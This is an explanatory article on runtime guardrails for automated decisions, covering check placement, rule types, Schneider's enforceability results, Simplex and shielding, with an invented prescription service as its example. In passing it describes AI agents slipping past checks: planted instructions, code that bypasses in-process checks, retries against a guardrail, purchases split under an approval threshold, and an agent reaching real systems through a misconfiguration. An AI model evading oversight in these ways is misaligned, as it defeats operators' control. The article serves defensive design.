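# Runtime guardrails for automated high-stakes decisions, and their limits against risks not yet identified

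## What a runtime guardrail is, and what it means for a risk to be unidentified

A runtime guardrail is a check that runs after an automated system proposes a decision and before that decision takes effect. The decision may be a payment, a prescription renewal, a trade or a command to a machine. The guardrail can allow, delay, alter or stop the decision, or send it to someone with more authority. Aircraft makers and stockbrokers have relied on such checks for decades. Interest in them has grown as organisations hand decisions to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with little supervision.

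One reason to add a separate check is that the underlying software is unreliable. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired a US National Academies study on the subject, says that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent performance, while engineers of safety-critical systems want something like one error in a billion. A guardrail can narrow that gap without a better model, but it is harder to say how far it can do so when nobody has thought of the danger.

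### From input to outcome

*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers decisions, predictions, recommendations and actions in which automation plays a key role that a person would otherwise have played. Such a decision is high-stakes when getting it wrong can seriously injure someone or cause a loss that is hard to reverse. The paper's main example is a bank loan. A learning algorithm uses the records of past borrowers to produce a model, which estimates each new applicant's probability of repayment. The bank's system then approves or refuses the loan based on that probability and anything else the bank cares about. A guardrail acts on this decision rather than on the model's estimate, so it can catch a loan for ten times the requested sum even when the estimate was sound.

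In a made-up example, a service processes 10,000 prescription renewals a day, and 20 of them, or one in 500, would seriously harm the patient if they went through. The operator of a real service would not know how many of its renewals would cause such harm.

A patient of this invented service asks for another 90 days of a blood-pressure drug. The input is the request, the old prescription and whatever records the service can read. The decision system (the software or AI agent whose decisions the guardrail checks) proposes a 90-day renewal. The guardrail compares the proposal with the records, finds nothing wrong and passes it. The effect is that the authorisation goes to the pharmacy and the patient can collect the drug. The outcome comes weeks later, when the patient is well or is in hospital with failing kidneys, and news of it may never reach the service. Because the guardrail runs before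 the outcome, it has to work from the input and the proposal.

Recent designs for AI agents follow the same sequence. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed next action. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) receive the agent's current plan and the full details of its proposed tool call, which is a request to an outside program.

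Other safeguards operate at different times. Testing before release covers a sample of cases and gives an error rate, which does not settle whether to send a particular patient's prescription renewal to the pharmacy. The sample is also a poorer guide for AI agents than for ordinary software. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that the same agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task, so testers have no single behaviour to verify. In an audit after the fact, auditors can see outcomes and take their time over them, but only after the patient has taken the tablets.

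Instructions to the model are the safeguard most often mistaken for a guardrail. An operator can tell an agent never to renew an opioid, and the agent will then do so less often. But Kaptein and colleagues observe that nothing prevents the action if the agent takes it anyway, whether through misreading or because someone has planted a contrary instruction in a document it reads. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, though this point hardly depends on them. They say the same of checks that run inside the agent's own process, since an agent that can write code could in principle write code that bypasses them. Removing a permission does enforce a limit, but it doesn't take context into account. For example, an agent with permission to read a database and to send email can leak the database. A guardrail in the full sense runs outside the decision system and can take account of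 what happened earlier.

A runtime guardrail is rarely used alone. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) combines pre-execution checks with narrow permissions, spending caps, test runs in an isolated environment, ways to undo an action, and human approval for irreversible actions.

### Five responses

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, uses the term "runtime guardrail" only for mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action during execution. This excludes policy documents and later audits.

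| Response | What happens to the proposed decision | In the invented prescription service |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | It takes effect as proposed | The 90-day renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Hold | It waits for a stated condition | The renewal waits for this month's kidney test |
| Block | It does not take effect | The service refuses to renew an opioid |
| Change | A modified version takes effect | The patient gets 30 days instead of 90 |
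| Escalate | It waits for a higher authority's answer | A physician decides |

Hold and escalate both suspend the decision but differ in what ends the wait. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that sends the decision to a person, a more authorised agent or an external workflow, and lets execution resume only when that authority responds. An email telling a manager that a payment has already gone out would not count as escalation, because the payment did not wait for the manager's response.

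Real designs mix the five. When *OSGuard*'s guardrail withholds approval, it returns a short explanation and the agent proposes something else. The guardrail never edits an action itself. *GuardianAgentBench* does much the same but limits retries, after which the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. Handing the correction back to the agent keeps the guardrail simple but gives the agent several attempts at getting past it.

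A flag is a guardrail's signal that a proposed decision may be harmful. A flag that the person or system proposing the decision can dismiss is a soft warning, while a stop they cannot override is a hard block. The fallback is whatever happens in place of a stopped decision, such as a phone call from a nurse. Because the check itself can crash or reach no answer, someone must choose in advance whether it will then fail closed, which stops the decision, or fail open, which lets it through.

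### How often it is right

Three proportions describe a guardrail's performance. The catch rate is the share of harmful decisions that it flags, and the remainder is the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless decisions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged decisions that are harmful. A guardrail can have a low false-alarm rate and still have low precision. In the invented service, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean about 100 harmless renewals flagged every day, compared with at most 20 harmful ones.

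Since January 2026 Utah has hosted a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic handles 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request in the first phase, and hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations and wanted more information in the other 9 per cent. The software escalated the remaining 28 per cent of cases, and the physician thought 69 per cent of those escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overcautious.

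Suppose that the thing to catch is a request that a physician would want to look into further. Out of every 100 requests, about 26 were then of that kind, and the software escalated about 19 of them, a catch rate of roughly 75 per cent. It also escalated about 9 of the 74 that needed no closer look, a false-alarm rate of about 12 per cent. Precision is the 69 per cent that the state published. (The escalations came from the decision system itself and not from a separate guardrail, but the sums are the same.)

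These figures are weak evidence of safety. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. More importantly, a physician's request for another lab result does not show that the patient would have come to harm. To calculate a catch rate for serious harm, someone would have to establish which renewals were dangerous, including any that looked fine to everyone.

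### Where such checks come from

The earliest devices resembling runtime guardrails were mechanical, such as the boiler safety valve, which opens at a set pressure. Nuclear reactors have circuits that shut them down when a reading crosses a limit. On the Airbus A320, in service since 1988, the flight computers in normal operation keep the aircraft within set limits even if the pilot's stick input would exceed them. In finance, a 2010 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders against credit and capital limits before the orders reach it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the engineering tradition behind such devices, in which experts analyse the whole system, write down the properties that keep it safe, and build a monitor that verifies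 those properties while the system runs. According to the paper, this approach works well when engineers can measure the state of the system and its surroundings, and can identify the hazards and define them formally.

The first guardrails for language models were filters that looked for forbidden content in what a user typed or what the model wrote. Once models could call tools, a model could write a polite reply while making a ruinous bank transfer. Koch cites a study, *Mind the GAP*, which found that safety in a model's text does not reliably carry over to its tool calls. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the shift to checking actions. GuardAgent, from 2024, turns written safety requirements into code that rejects or modifies an agent's planned actions. VeriGuard, from 2025, first specifies a policy offline and then checks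 each action against it. The paper rates the guarantees of both above those of text filters, but notes that both require precise specifications that people have to engineer by hand. Those people have to know about the hazard, just as the designer of a safety valve had to know about pressure.

### Identified and unidentified risks

Some of the ways a renewal can hurt a patient are already listed, each with a check. For example, if the invented service has a rule against renewing two drugs that together cause bleeding, then bleeding from that pair is an identified risk. The check may still miss cases because the rule is badly written or the record is out of date. These are faults in how the check performs, and the operator can look for them.

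Other risks have been identified but have no check, often because the service lacks the necessary information. It may know that patients get drugs from other clinics but be unable to see which drugs. For Utah's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether renewals should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. In other cases the information is available but no precise rule covers the risk. Koch uses the example of a hypothetical purchasing agent and concludes that a rule can restrict it to approved vendors, but that "rank suppliers fairly" is too open-ended to check before each action and should be left to audits and human review. An operator may also leave a known risk unchecked because the check would cost too much. In all these cases, people can still see the gap and argue about it. Utah's Medical Licensing Board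 did so in April 2026, when it asked for the pilot to be suspended because, in its view, renewing a prescription requires clinical reassessment, for instance for side effects and new drug interactions.

An unidentified risk is one that no one responsible for the system has described, even if someone else has. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) separates "known unknowns", which are identified hazards that people understand imperfectly, from "unknown unknowns", which no one has identified, and acknowledges that a single event can be both. The 1987 stock market crash, for example, surprised almost everyone, but a few people saw it coming. Similarly, if a hospital across the country has published a warning about a drug and nobody at the invented service has read it, the risk is unidentified for the service, and the remedy is to read more. An unidentified risk can also be common, since a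 harm that affects one in ten patients can go undescribed for years, while a one-in-a-million allergic reaction is an identified risk if it is printed on the package leaflet.

Unidentified risks take two forms. In the first, people know about the harm but not about one of the ways it can happen. Doctors had long known that too much of a blood-pressure drug in the bloodstream is dangerous. In 1989, researchers studying how the drug felodipine interacts with alcohol used grapefruit juice to hide the taste, and found that the juice itself sharply raised the level of the drug. Before then, a check on dose and interacting medicines would have passed a patient who drank grapefruit juice every morning. A blood test for the drug could still have caught the excess, even if nobody understood the cause.

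In the other form, nobody has identified the harm. From the late 1950s, doctors prescribed thalidomide as a sedative, and to pregnant women for nausea, until physicians linked it to severe malformations in newborns in 1961. Regulators at the time did not generally require tests for harm to a foetus. A guardrail of that period could have correctly checked every prescription for overdose, allergy and drug interactions, but its designers would have had no reason to make it measure anything related to the malformations.

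An unfamiliar input is a case unlike those that a system's builders trained or tested it on. A novelty detector is a model that tries to spot such inputs by scoring how much each case differs from its reference data. These detectors are worth having because machine-learning systems tend to fail when they encounter novelty, according to Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, whom Frueh quotes. But Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that recognising inputs that differ from the training data is a different task from recognising wrong predictions, so ranking monitors on how well they detect unfamiliar inputs does not show which best detects errors. The reason, according to Dario and colleagues, is that a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones.

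The gap is even wider when a guardrail has to detect an unidentified risk. The first request for a drug that went on sale last week is unfamiliar to the invented service, but it may be harmless, or dangerous in a way the leaflet fully describes. Thalidomide prescriptions were very familiar in 1960, when the drug's risk of causing birth defects had not yet been identified.

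## Choosing which decisions to check and where to place the check

Before writing any rules, an operator has to decide what to check. The operator first lists every decision the system makes. For each one, the operator finds the last moment before it becomes irreversible and asks whether the data available to a check at that moment would show the harm. If not, the operator can give the check more data, move it or rely on another safeguard.

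The list should include refusals and changes to records as well as the obvious actions. For the invented prescription service, part of it might look like this:

| Decision (invented service) | Last moment to stop it | Would the harm show in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a drug | Before the authorisation goes to the pharmacy | Often, but not if it comes from a drug that another clinic prescribed |
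| Refuse a renewal | Before the patient runs out of tablets | Only if the service knows how many tablets are left |
| Delete an allergy from the record | Before the next renewal that relies on the record | Partly: a check can spot the deletion but not whether the patient is still allergic |

The pharmacy could cancel an authorisation until the patient collects the tablets, but only if someone there reads the message in time. The service should therefore treat sending the authorisation as the irreversible step and run the check just before it. A late check also covers the decision in its final form. If a later step changes a 30-day renewal to 90 days after the check has approved it, the 90-day renewal goes out unchecked. However, steps before a late check may already have had effects. If an agent cancels the old prescription and the guardrail then blocks the new one, the patient has neither,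 so the check has to come before the cancellation.

In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the software company Coralogix, says that requiring human approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents. He proposes instead that agents be allowed to run read-only queries within an approved scope, that reversible changes get tighter checks, and that irreversible or far-reaching changes require a person's approval. This is a vendor's account of its own practice, but it fits the procedure above because it sorts actions by what they can change.

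### Which requirements suit a runtime check

Koch's method rewrites a requirement from a standard or company policy as a tuple of seven parts, κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. One of his examples is the rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders.

| Part | Meaning | Approved-vendor rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The purchasing agent |
| x | The kind of action | Creating a purchase order |
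| r | The resource or outside effect to protect | The vendor record |
| φ | The condition that must hold | The vendor is on the approved list |
| δ | The control's decision | Allow or deny |
| ε | The evidence it leaves | A signed record of the decision |
| o | The accountable owner | The procurement department |

Filling in the tuple shows where a requirement is incomplete. For example, if nobody owns the approved vendor list, a bankrupt vendor will stay on it.

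The next step is to score the requirement on six criteria. A "yes" to each of these questions favours a runtime check:

- **Timing:** must someone prevent the harm before the action happens?
- **Observability:** can a machine read the relevant facts before the action?
- **Determinacy:** can someone write the policy as a precise rule?
- **Judgement:** can the check do without much social or ethical judgement?
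- **Reversibility:** would a mistake be hard to undo?
- **Evidence:** can the system log what the control did and who was responsible?

These are rules of thumb, with no weights or pass mark. Koch adds that the organisation must be able to tolerate the interruption. The remaining steps are to assign the requirement to a layer and to name the evidence and the owner. The layer can be system design, runtime checks, later audit or a mixture, and ambiguous cases go to a person.

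In Koch's worked case, a purchasing agent compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. The approved-vendor rule scores high because the order identifies the vendor and the list of approved vendors already exists. A rule that a person must approve purchases above EUR 5,000, an illustrative threshold, scores high for similar reasons. The requirement to rank suppliers fairly scores low, and Koch leaves it to audits and human review. An operator could replace it with "obtain three quotes", which a machine can check, but an agent could obtain three quotes and still favour one supplier. Koch warns about reducing a broad requirement to a misleading heuristic in this way.

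The other two requirements in the case involve different layers. Limiting the agent to the systems it needs depends mainly on which credentials it gets. Making every action traceable requires logging while the agent runs, but people replay and review the logs afterwards.

Even a rule that scores high can fail to serve its purpose. An agent that splits a EUR 6,000 purchase into two orders of EUR 3,000 never triggers the approval rule. To catch this, the check has to add up orders to the same vendor, so it needs a record of earlier decisions.

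Koch presents the method as a proposal and leaves empirical validation to future work. He offers no evidence that teams using the rubric place their checks better than other teams, or that two teams would score the same requirement similarly.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping

The rubric draws on a mathematical result from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) about which rules a monitor can enforce. The monitor watches one run of a program and ends the run if the next step would break a rule. Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation occurs at a definite step and which nothing the program does later can correct. Formally, if P is the set of permitted runs, then for every run σ outside P there is some number of steps i such that no continuation of the first i steps of σ belongs to P.

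His simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on, it ends the run if the program tries to send a message. *VIGIL* (2026) applies rules of the same class to AI agents, such as requiring an agent to validate certain files before a later step uses them.

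The repaired spending rule is a safety property too. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) gives the similar example of a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The monitor keeps a daily total for each recipient and blocks any transfer that would push it over the cap. This catches split payments, but harm can also build up over several steps in ways that no running total captures. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current runtime monitors for agents combine practicality and demonstrated safety gains better than the alternatives, but their guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon.

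Fairness across many decisions is not a safety property. Suppose a bank requires approval rates for two groups to differ by no more than 5 percentage points over the life of its lending system. After 200 applications, the system has approved 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other. Later decisions could still close this 10-point gap, so no single decision has broken the rule for good. The bank could set the monitor to stop the system whenever the current gap exceeds 5 points, but that is a much stricter rule. If the first two applicants came from different groups and the system approved one and refused the other, the gap would be 100 points and the monitor would stop the system after two decisions.

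Adding a deadline makes it clear when the rule has been broken. If the gap must be within 5 points at the end of every 1,000 applications, anyone can tell at application 1,000 whether the bank has complied. Schneider makes the same point about access to a shared resource, where replacing "nobody waits for ever" with "nobody waits longer than a set time" creates a definite moment of violation. But halting the bank's system at application 999 is still a poor remedy, because it leaves every unfairly refused applicant without a loan.

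Schneider's monitor also cannot check some fairness rules, because it has information only about the run that happened. A rule might require, for example, that an applicant would have had the same answer if she had belonged to the other group. An operator could test this by running the model again with the group changed, but the check would then need access to the model as well as to its decision.

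### What delaying and changing decisions adds

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors, called edit automata, that can suppress a program's actions and insert new ones as well as stop the program. In its example, customers may take apples and pay for them in either order, but must pay for the number they take. A monitor that can only stop the program has no good response when a customer takes apples before paying. If it allows the action, the customer may never pay, and if it stops the program, it may turn away someone who was about to pay. An edit automaton withholds the taking until the customer pays, then releases both actions together. If the customer does anything else first, the automaton issues a warning and the sale does not happen.

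Ligatti and colleagues prove that, for runs that eventually end, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a finished run. The automaton holds back every action until the sequence so far is valid, then releases them. To do this, it must be free to delay and rearrange actions. If it has to release each valid action before considering the next, it can enforce only safety properties, unless something else already restricts what the program can do.

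Many high-stakes decisions do not allow that freedom. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) uses email as an example. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for a reply, and then decide whether to send it. Ray applies the point to AI agents that make irreversible payments. A guardrail that must decide before each payment cannot enforce a rule that every payment is eventually confirmed, because it cannot recall a payment once made, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops customers who would have confirmed. In the invented prescription service, the guardrail can hold a renewal until a kidney test arrives only because the patient still has tablets left.

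A guardrail that can change decisions can enforce some fairness rules. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company hiring a customer-service team in a country with two official languages. The numbers of speakers of each language may differ by at most 10 per cent of the team's size. For each candidate, a separate program called a shield receives the candidate's language, the hiring model's recommendation and the cost of overriding it, and makes the final decision. The shield works backwards from the end of the hiring round, assigning an infinite cost to any final team outside the limit, and at each step picks the decision with the lowest expected cost. It needs only a few counts of past candidates and decisions, which keeps the calculation manageable.

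Cano and colleagues tested shields on models trained on well-known datasets. Over a fixed number of decisions, the shielded systems met the limit in every run, usually with little loss of usefulness. Tighter limits caused greater losses. When the limit had to hold at the end of each successive period, the guarantee depended on assumptions about how rarely members of each group appeared, and a few runs failed. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) replaces certainty at fixed intervals with a high probability of fairness in the short term and a guarantee of fairness in the long run.

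Such a shield can harm individuals. A candidate late in the round can lose a job the model recommended her for because of whom the company hired earlier. Someone also has to choose the 10 per cent limit and decide that it is the right measure of fairness here, so a shield would not settle what a fair ranking of suppliers is.

### Keeping the check outside the decision system

These results all assume that the monitor receives every relevant action and that the program cannot tamper with it. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* trace both conditions to the "reference monitor" that Anderson described in 1972. Running the check outside the agent's own process helps protect it from tampering, but does not stop an agent that has another route to the same effect. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system,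 and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. If the agent in the invented prescription service can also email the pharmacist, a check on electronic authorisations does not cover those emails.

Separate permissions close such routes more reliably than a longer list of rules. If only the guardrail holds the key that signs pharmacy authorisations, the agent can propose a renewal but cannot issue one, by email or otherwise. Assaraf told Help Net Security about a similar arrangement, in which the check sits between the agent and its tools and the agent never receives unrestricted credentials. He cited a cybersecurity test in which a configuration error gave a Gemini agent internet access, and the agent entered three real systems before it detected the mistake and stopped. In his view, the missing controls included network isolation, a list of permitted targets and an independent authorisation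 check.

The check also needs data that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent summarises the patient's record and the guardrail reads only the summary, the guardrail can't catch an allergy that the agent left out. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests small programs that run before each action and directly read the agent's proposed tool call and the state of the database. On its benchmark, these checks could improve task completion as well as safety, because some of the blocked actions would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. Ray's cap on transfers takes the date from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied the date itself could reset the cap by reporting a new day.

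Giving the guardrail its own connection to a data source helps little if the source is wrong. If the agent and the guardrail both read an out-of-date medication list, they will make the same mistake. Separation also creates a security risk, because a guardrail that holds the signing key and can read patients' records is itself a worthwhile target for attackers.

### When the check itself fails

A guardrail will sometimes crash, run out of time or lack the data it needs. If it fails open, decisions go ahead unchecked, so the harm it was meant to prevent can occur, and an attacker has a reason to crash it. If it fails closed, decisions stop, so every fault interrupts the service, and an attacker can shut the service down by crashing the guardrail.

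Blocking an action causes delay and may lead to retries. Ray's model leaves out both, and in it blocking is always safe because a blocked action has no outside effect and so cannot break a safety rule. Delay matters because a limit on how many seconds someone may wait is a safety property, and Schneider shows that his monitor cannot enforce it, since stopping the program does not stop time from passing. Blocking is even less neutral for a machine in motion, such as an aircraft, which keeps flying when the guardrail rejects a command to turn.

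As a rough comparison, suppose the invented prescription service receives 10,000 renewals during an outage, 20 of them harmful, and its guardrail would normally catch 15 of those. Failing open lets the 15 through, while failing closed holds all 10,000 renewals until the guardrail can check them. Failing closed therefore does less harm if fewer than 15 of the 10,000 patients come to serious harm from the wait. An hour's wait would harm hardly anyone if most patients ask for a renewal before their tablets run out. After several days, some would have none left, and stopping certain blood-pressure drugs suddenly is dangerous. The service could fail closed at first and, after a day, send the held renewals to physicians, starting with the patients who have the fewest tablets, if enough physicians are available.

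The choice can also differ between decisions in the same system. For example, if a broker's check fails, the broker can stop new orders but still let traders cancel open ones, since a cancellation usually reduces what the firm can lose.

A guardrail can also fail open without anyone choosing that behavior. A rule that blocks a renewal when the patient's kidney-function score is below 30 may let the renewal through when the patient has no score on file, unless its author specified what to do when the score is missing.

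## Writing rules that stop a decision

A guardrail rule checks a proposed decision against a condition written in advance and stops the decision if it doesn't meet that condition. Most rules are value limits, lists, consistency checks or requirements for evidence. In a few settings, mostly machines with well-understood physics, designers can also prove that the system will never reach a state they have defined as unsafe.

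### Four types of rule

A value limit stops a decision when a number is too high or too low. Whoever writes the limit has to get the unit and the period right as well as the number. The invented prescription service might cap a single dose of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, at 25 mg. Patients normally take it once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. The cap would allow a renewal for 10 mg a day, which comes to 70 mg a week, so the rule has to cap the weekly total.

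A list rule permits or forbids named items. For example, the service might keep a list of drugs it is allowed to renew, or a list of drugs it is not allowed to renew, such as opioids.

A consistency check compares two records that ought to agree. Before each renewal, the service can compare the proposed drug, strength and directions with those on the last prescription a physician signed. If the physician wrote 5 mg and the agent proposes 50 mg, the check stops the renewal, even if the service has no list of dangerous doses for that drug. The check doesn't show which record is wrong, and it misses any error that both records contain.

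The last type of rule requires evidence. The service might refuse to renew a drug that the kidneys clear from the body unless the patient has had a kidney test in the past 12 months. This rule catches a missing test, which a badly written value limit can let through. But a rule that checks only whether a test exists will allow the renewal for a patient whose test showed failing kidneys, so the service also needs a value limit on the result.

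### Permit-lists and forbid-lists

A permit-list stops any item that nobody has considered, while a forbid-list lets it through. Suppose that 300 of the invented service's 10,000 daily renewals are for drugs that nobody there has assessed, and that one of the 300 would seriously harm the patient. A permit-list stops all 300, which catches the harmful renewal but leaves someone to deal with 299 harmless ones. A forbid-list lets all 300 through, including the harmful one.

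The 299 harmless stops are a drawback, but the operator can reduce them by using the stopped renewals to find the most common unlisted drugs and assessing those first. Under a forbid-list, renewals of unassessed drugs go through like any others, so nothing alerts the operator to assess them. A permit-list is therefore the better default for decisions that are hard to undo, as long as someone has time to review what it stops. A forbid-list makes more sense when the possible actions are too varied to list and most of them are harmless.

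A permit-list protects only against unlisted items, and a listed drug can still do harm in a way nobody has noticed. A West German permit-list of 1960 would probably have included thalidomide. The service could narrow its list by permitting a drug only for certain patients, such as adults under 75 with normal kidney function who take no other medicine. It would then let through fewer unexamined combinations, but it would also stop many more harmless renewals.

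Both kinds of list can also fail because they match names without checking what the names refer to. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) tested a simple check on an AI agent that writes computer files. The check compared the agent's declared location with lists of permitted and forbidden locations. In 12 test cases, the declared location was permitted but was a link to a file elsewhere. The check passed all 12 because it did not look up where the link led. Similarly, a forbid-list that contains "oxycodone" will miss a request for OxyContin, a brand of the same drug, unless the service first converts every name to its active ingredient.

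### The Simplex architecture

Stopping a decision is a poor response when the machine keeps moving, so the Simplex architecture provides a fallback. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates this design to about 20 years earlier. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. Engineers also build a simple safety controller and verify it in advance. A decision module checks each command from the complex controller and switches to the safety controller if the command would bring the machine too close to danger. In Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from hitting the ground, the safety controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

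The proof of safety uses two sets of states, where a state is everything relevant about the machine at one moment, such as its position and speed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety constraint. The recoverable states are a subset of the admissible ones, and the safety controller can keep the machine in that subset once it is there. At each step, the decision module accepts the complex controller's command only if it leads to a recoverable state. Otherwise the safety controller acts, and its command leads to a recoverable state too. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in the recoverable set whatever the complex controller proposes, so nobody has to verify the complex controller.

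A warehouse cart moving towards a wall at 4 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. The decision module acts every tenth of a second. In that time the complex controller could speed the cart up to 4.1 metres per second and bring it 0.4 metres closer to the wall, and stopping would then take 4.2 metres. The module therefore has to start braking when the wall is about 4.6 metres away.

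Engineers calculate the recoverable set from a model of the physics, and the proof holds only if that model is right. If the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well, the cart needs 8 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 2.6 metres per second, even though every component worked as designed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that safe switching depends on how well engineers can describe the recoverable region.

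The proof also assumes that the safety controller and the decision module both work correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, 2017). Verifying the safety controller in advance is less essential. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that step with checks while the system runs, proves that this version is also safe, and applies it to simulated groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural-network controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands.

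Simplex is hard to apply to the invented prescription service. A cart can brake, but the service has no action that is safe for every patient, because either renewing or refusing a drug can cause harm.

### Shielding a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It learns a policy, which picks an action in each situation and may be too complicated to verify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to control such a policy with a shield, like the one in the hiring example. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or checks the choice afterwards and replaces it if it is unsafe.

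To build a shield, engineers need a precise safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. A computer then treats the problem as a game in which the system chooses an action and the environment can respond with any outcome the model allows, including the worst. The computer starts with the set of all states in which the system has not broken the rule. It repeatedly removes any state from which the environment could force the system out of the set, whatever the system did, until no such states remain. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in the remaining set.

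This calculation lets a shield act well before anything goes wrong. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. Suppose the invented prescription service must never let patients run out of tablets and must never renew a certain drug without a recent kidney test. Test results take up to two weeks. If a patient has one week of tablets left and no recent test, neither rule has been broken yet, but the service may already be unable to keep both. The calculation rules out this state, so the shield makes the service order the test while the patient still has at least two weeks of tablets.

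The proof assumes that the model is conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment can do. If a strike at the laboratory delays results to three weeks, the guarantee no longer holds. The model can be coarse and include events that never happen, but this makes the shield stricter. If the model allowed six weeks for results, the guarantee would hold through the strike, but every test would have to be ordered a month earlier.

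*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically for small grid worlds, so users do not have to write or inspect it. This works because a grid world is itself a program with known rules, but no such program exists for a pharmacy's patients.

Imperfect sensors weaken the guarantee further. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) derives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, and this bound shrinks with every step. If the bound for one step is 99.9 per cent, the bound for 1,000 steps is about 37 per cent. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof does not show this. The bound also holds only if the sensors' true error pattern lies within the range that the engineers estimated from data.

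A shield of the original kind blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. In many settings that rules out almost every action. An operator might prefer to accept a small probability of harm, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can then both guarantee safety and allow every safe policy.

Their proof uses a small example, in effect a coin toss that sends the system to one of two rooms. Each room offers a safe action and an action that is certain to cause harm, and the overall probability of harm must not exceed one half. A policy that takes the harmful action only in the first room meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the second. A shield that allows both policies has to permit the harmful action in both rooms. But a third policy can then take it in both, which makes harm certain.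 The shield can't prevent this, because it observes only the room the system enters and not what the policy would have done in the other one. Schneider's monitor has the same limitation.

Heck and colleagues offer compromises, including a shield designed for the worst case of whatever it cannot observe. In their experiments, it permitted the same actions as the original kind. Another shield, designed for the best case, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. They also build shields incrementally from logged decisions. These shields stay safe and permit more actions as the log grows, but they may need very large logs.

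Neither Simplex nor shielding protects against a harm that the designers left out of their definition of an unsafe state.

### Combining several checks

When several checks examine the same decision, the operator has to combine their results into one verdict. The strictest rule stops the decision if any check raises an alarm. Another rule gives each alarm a weight and stops the decision if the total weight of the alarms that go off reaches a threshold.

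Zabolotnii took his example of a weighted sum from a software vendor's documentation. The weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the threshold is 0.6. No single alarm reaches the threshold, and the two lighter alarms together score only 0.55, so the sum stops a decision only when the heaviest alarm and at least one other go off. Suppose the invented service gave 0.45 to a recorded allergy, 0.30 to a dangerous drug interaction and 0.25 to a missing kidney test. It would renew penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy if neither of the other two alarms went off.

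Zabolotnii proves when a weighted rule agrees with the rule that any alarm stops the decision, for alarms that either sound or don't. Let mᵢ be 1 if alarm i sounds and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be its positive weight. The weighted rule stops the decision when Σ wᵢmᵢ ≥ τ, where τ is a positive threshold. If each alarm sounds alone in at least one case, the two rules agree in every case if and only if τ is no greater than the smallest weight.

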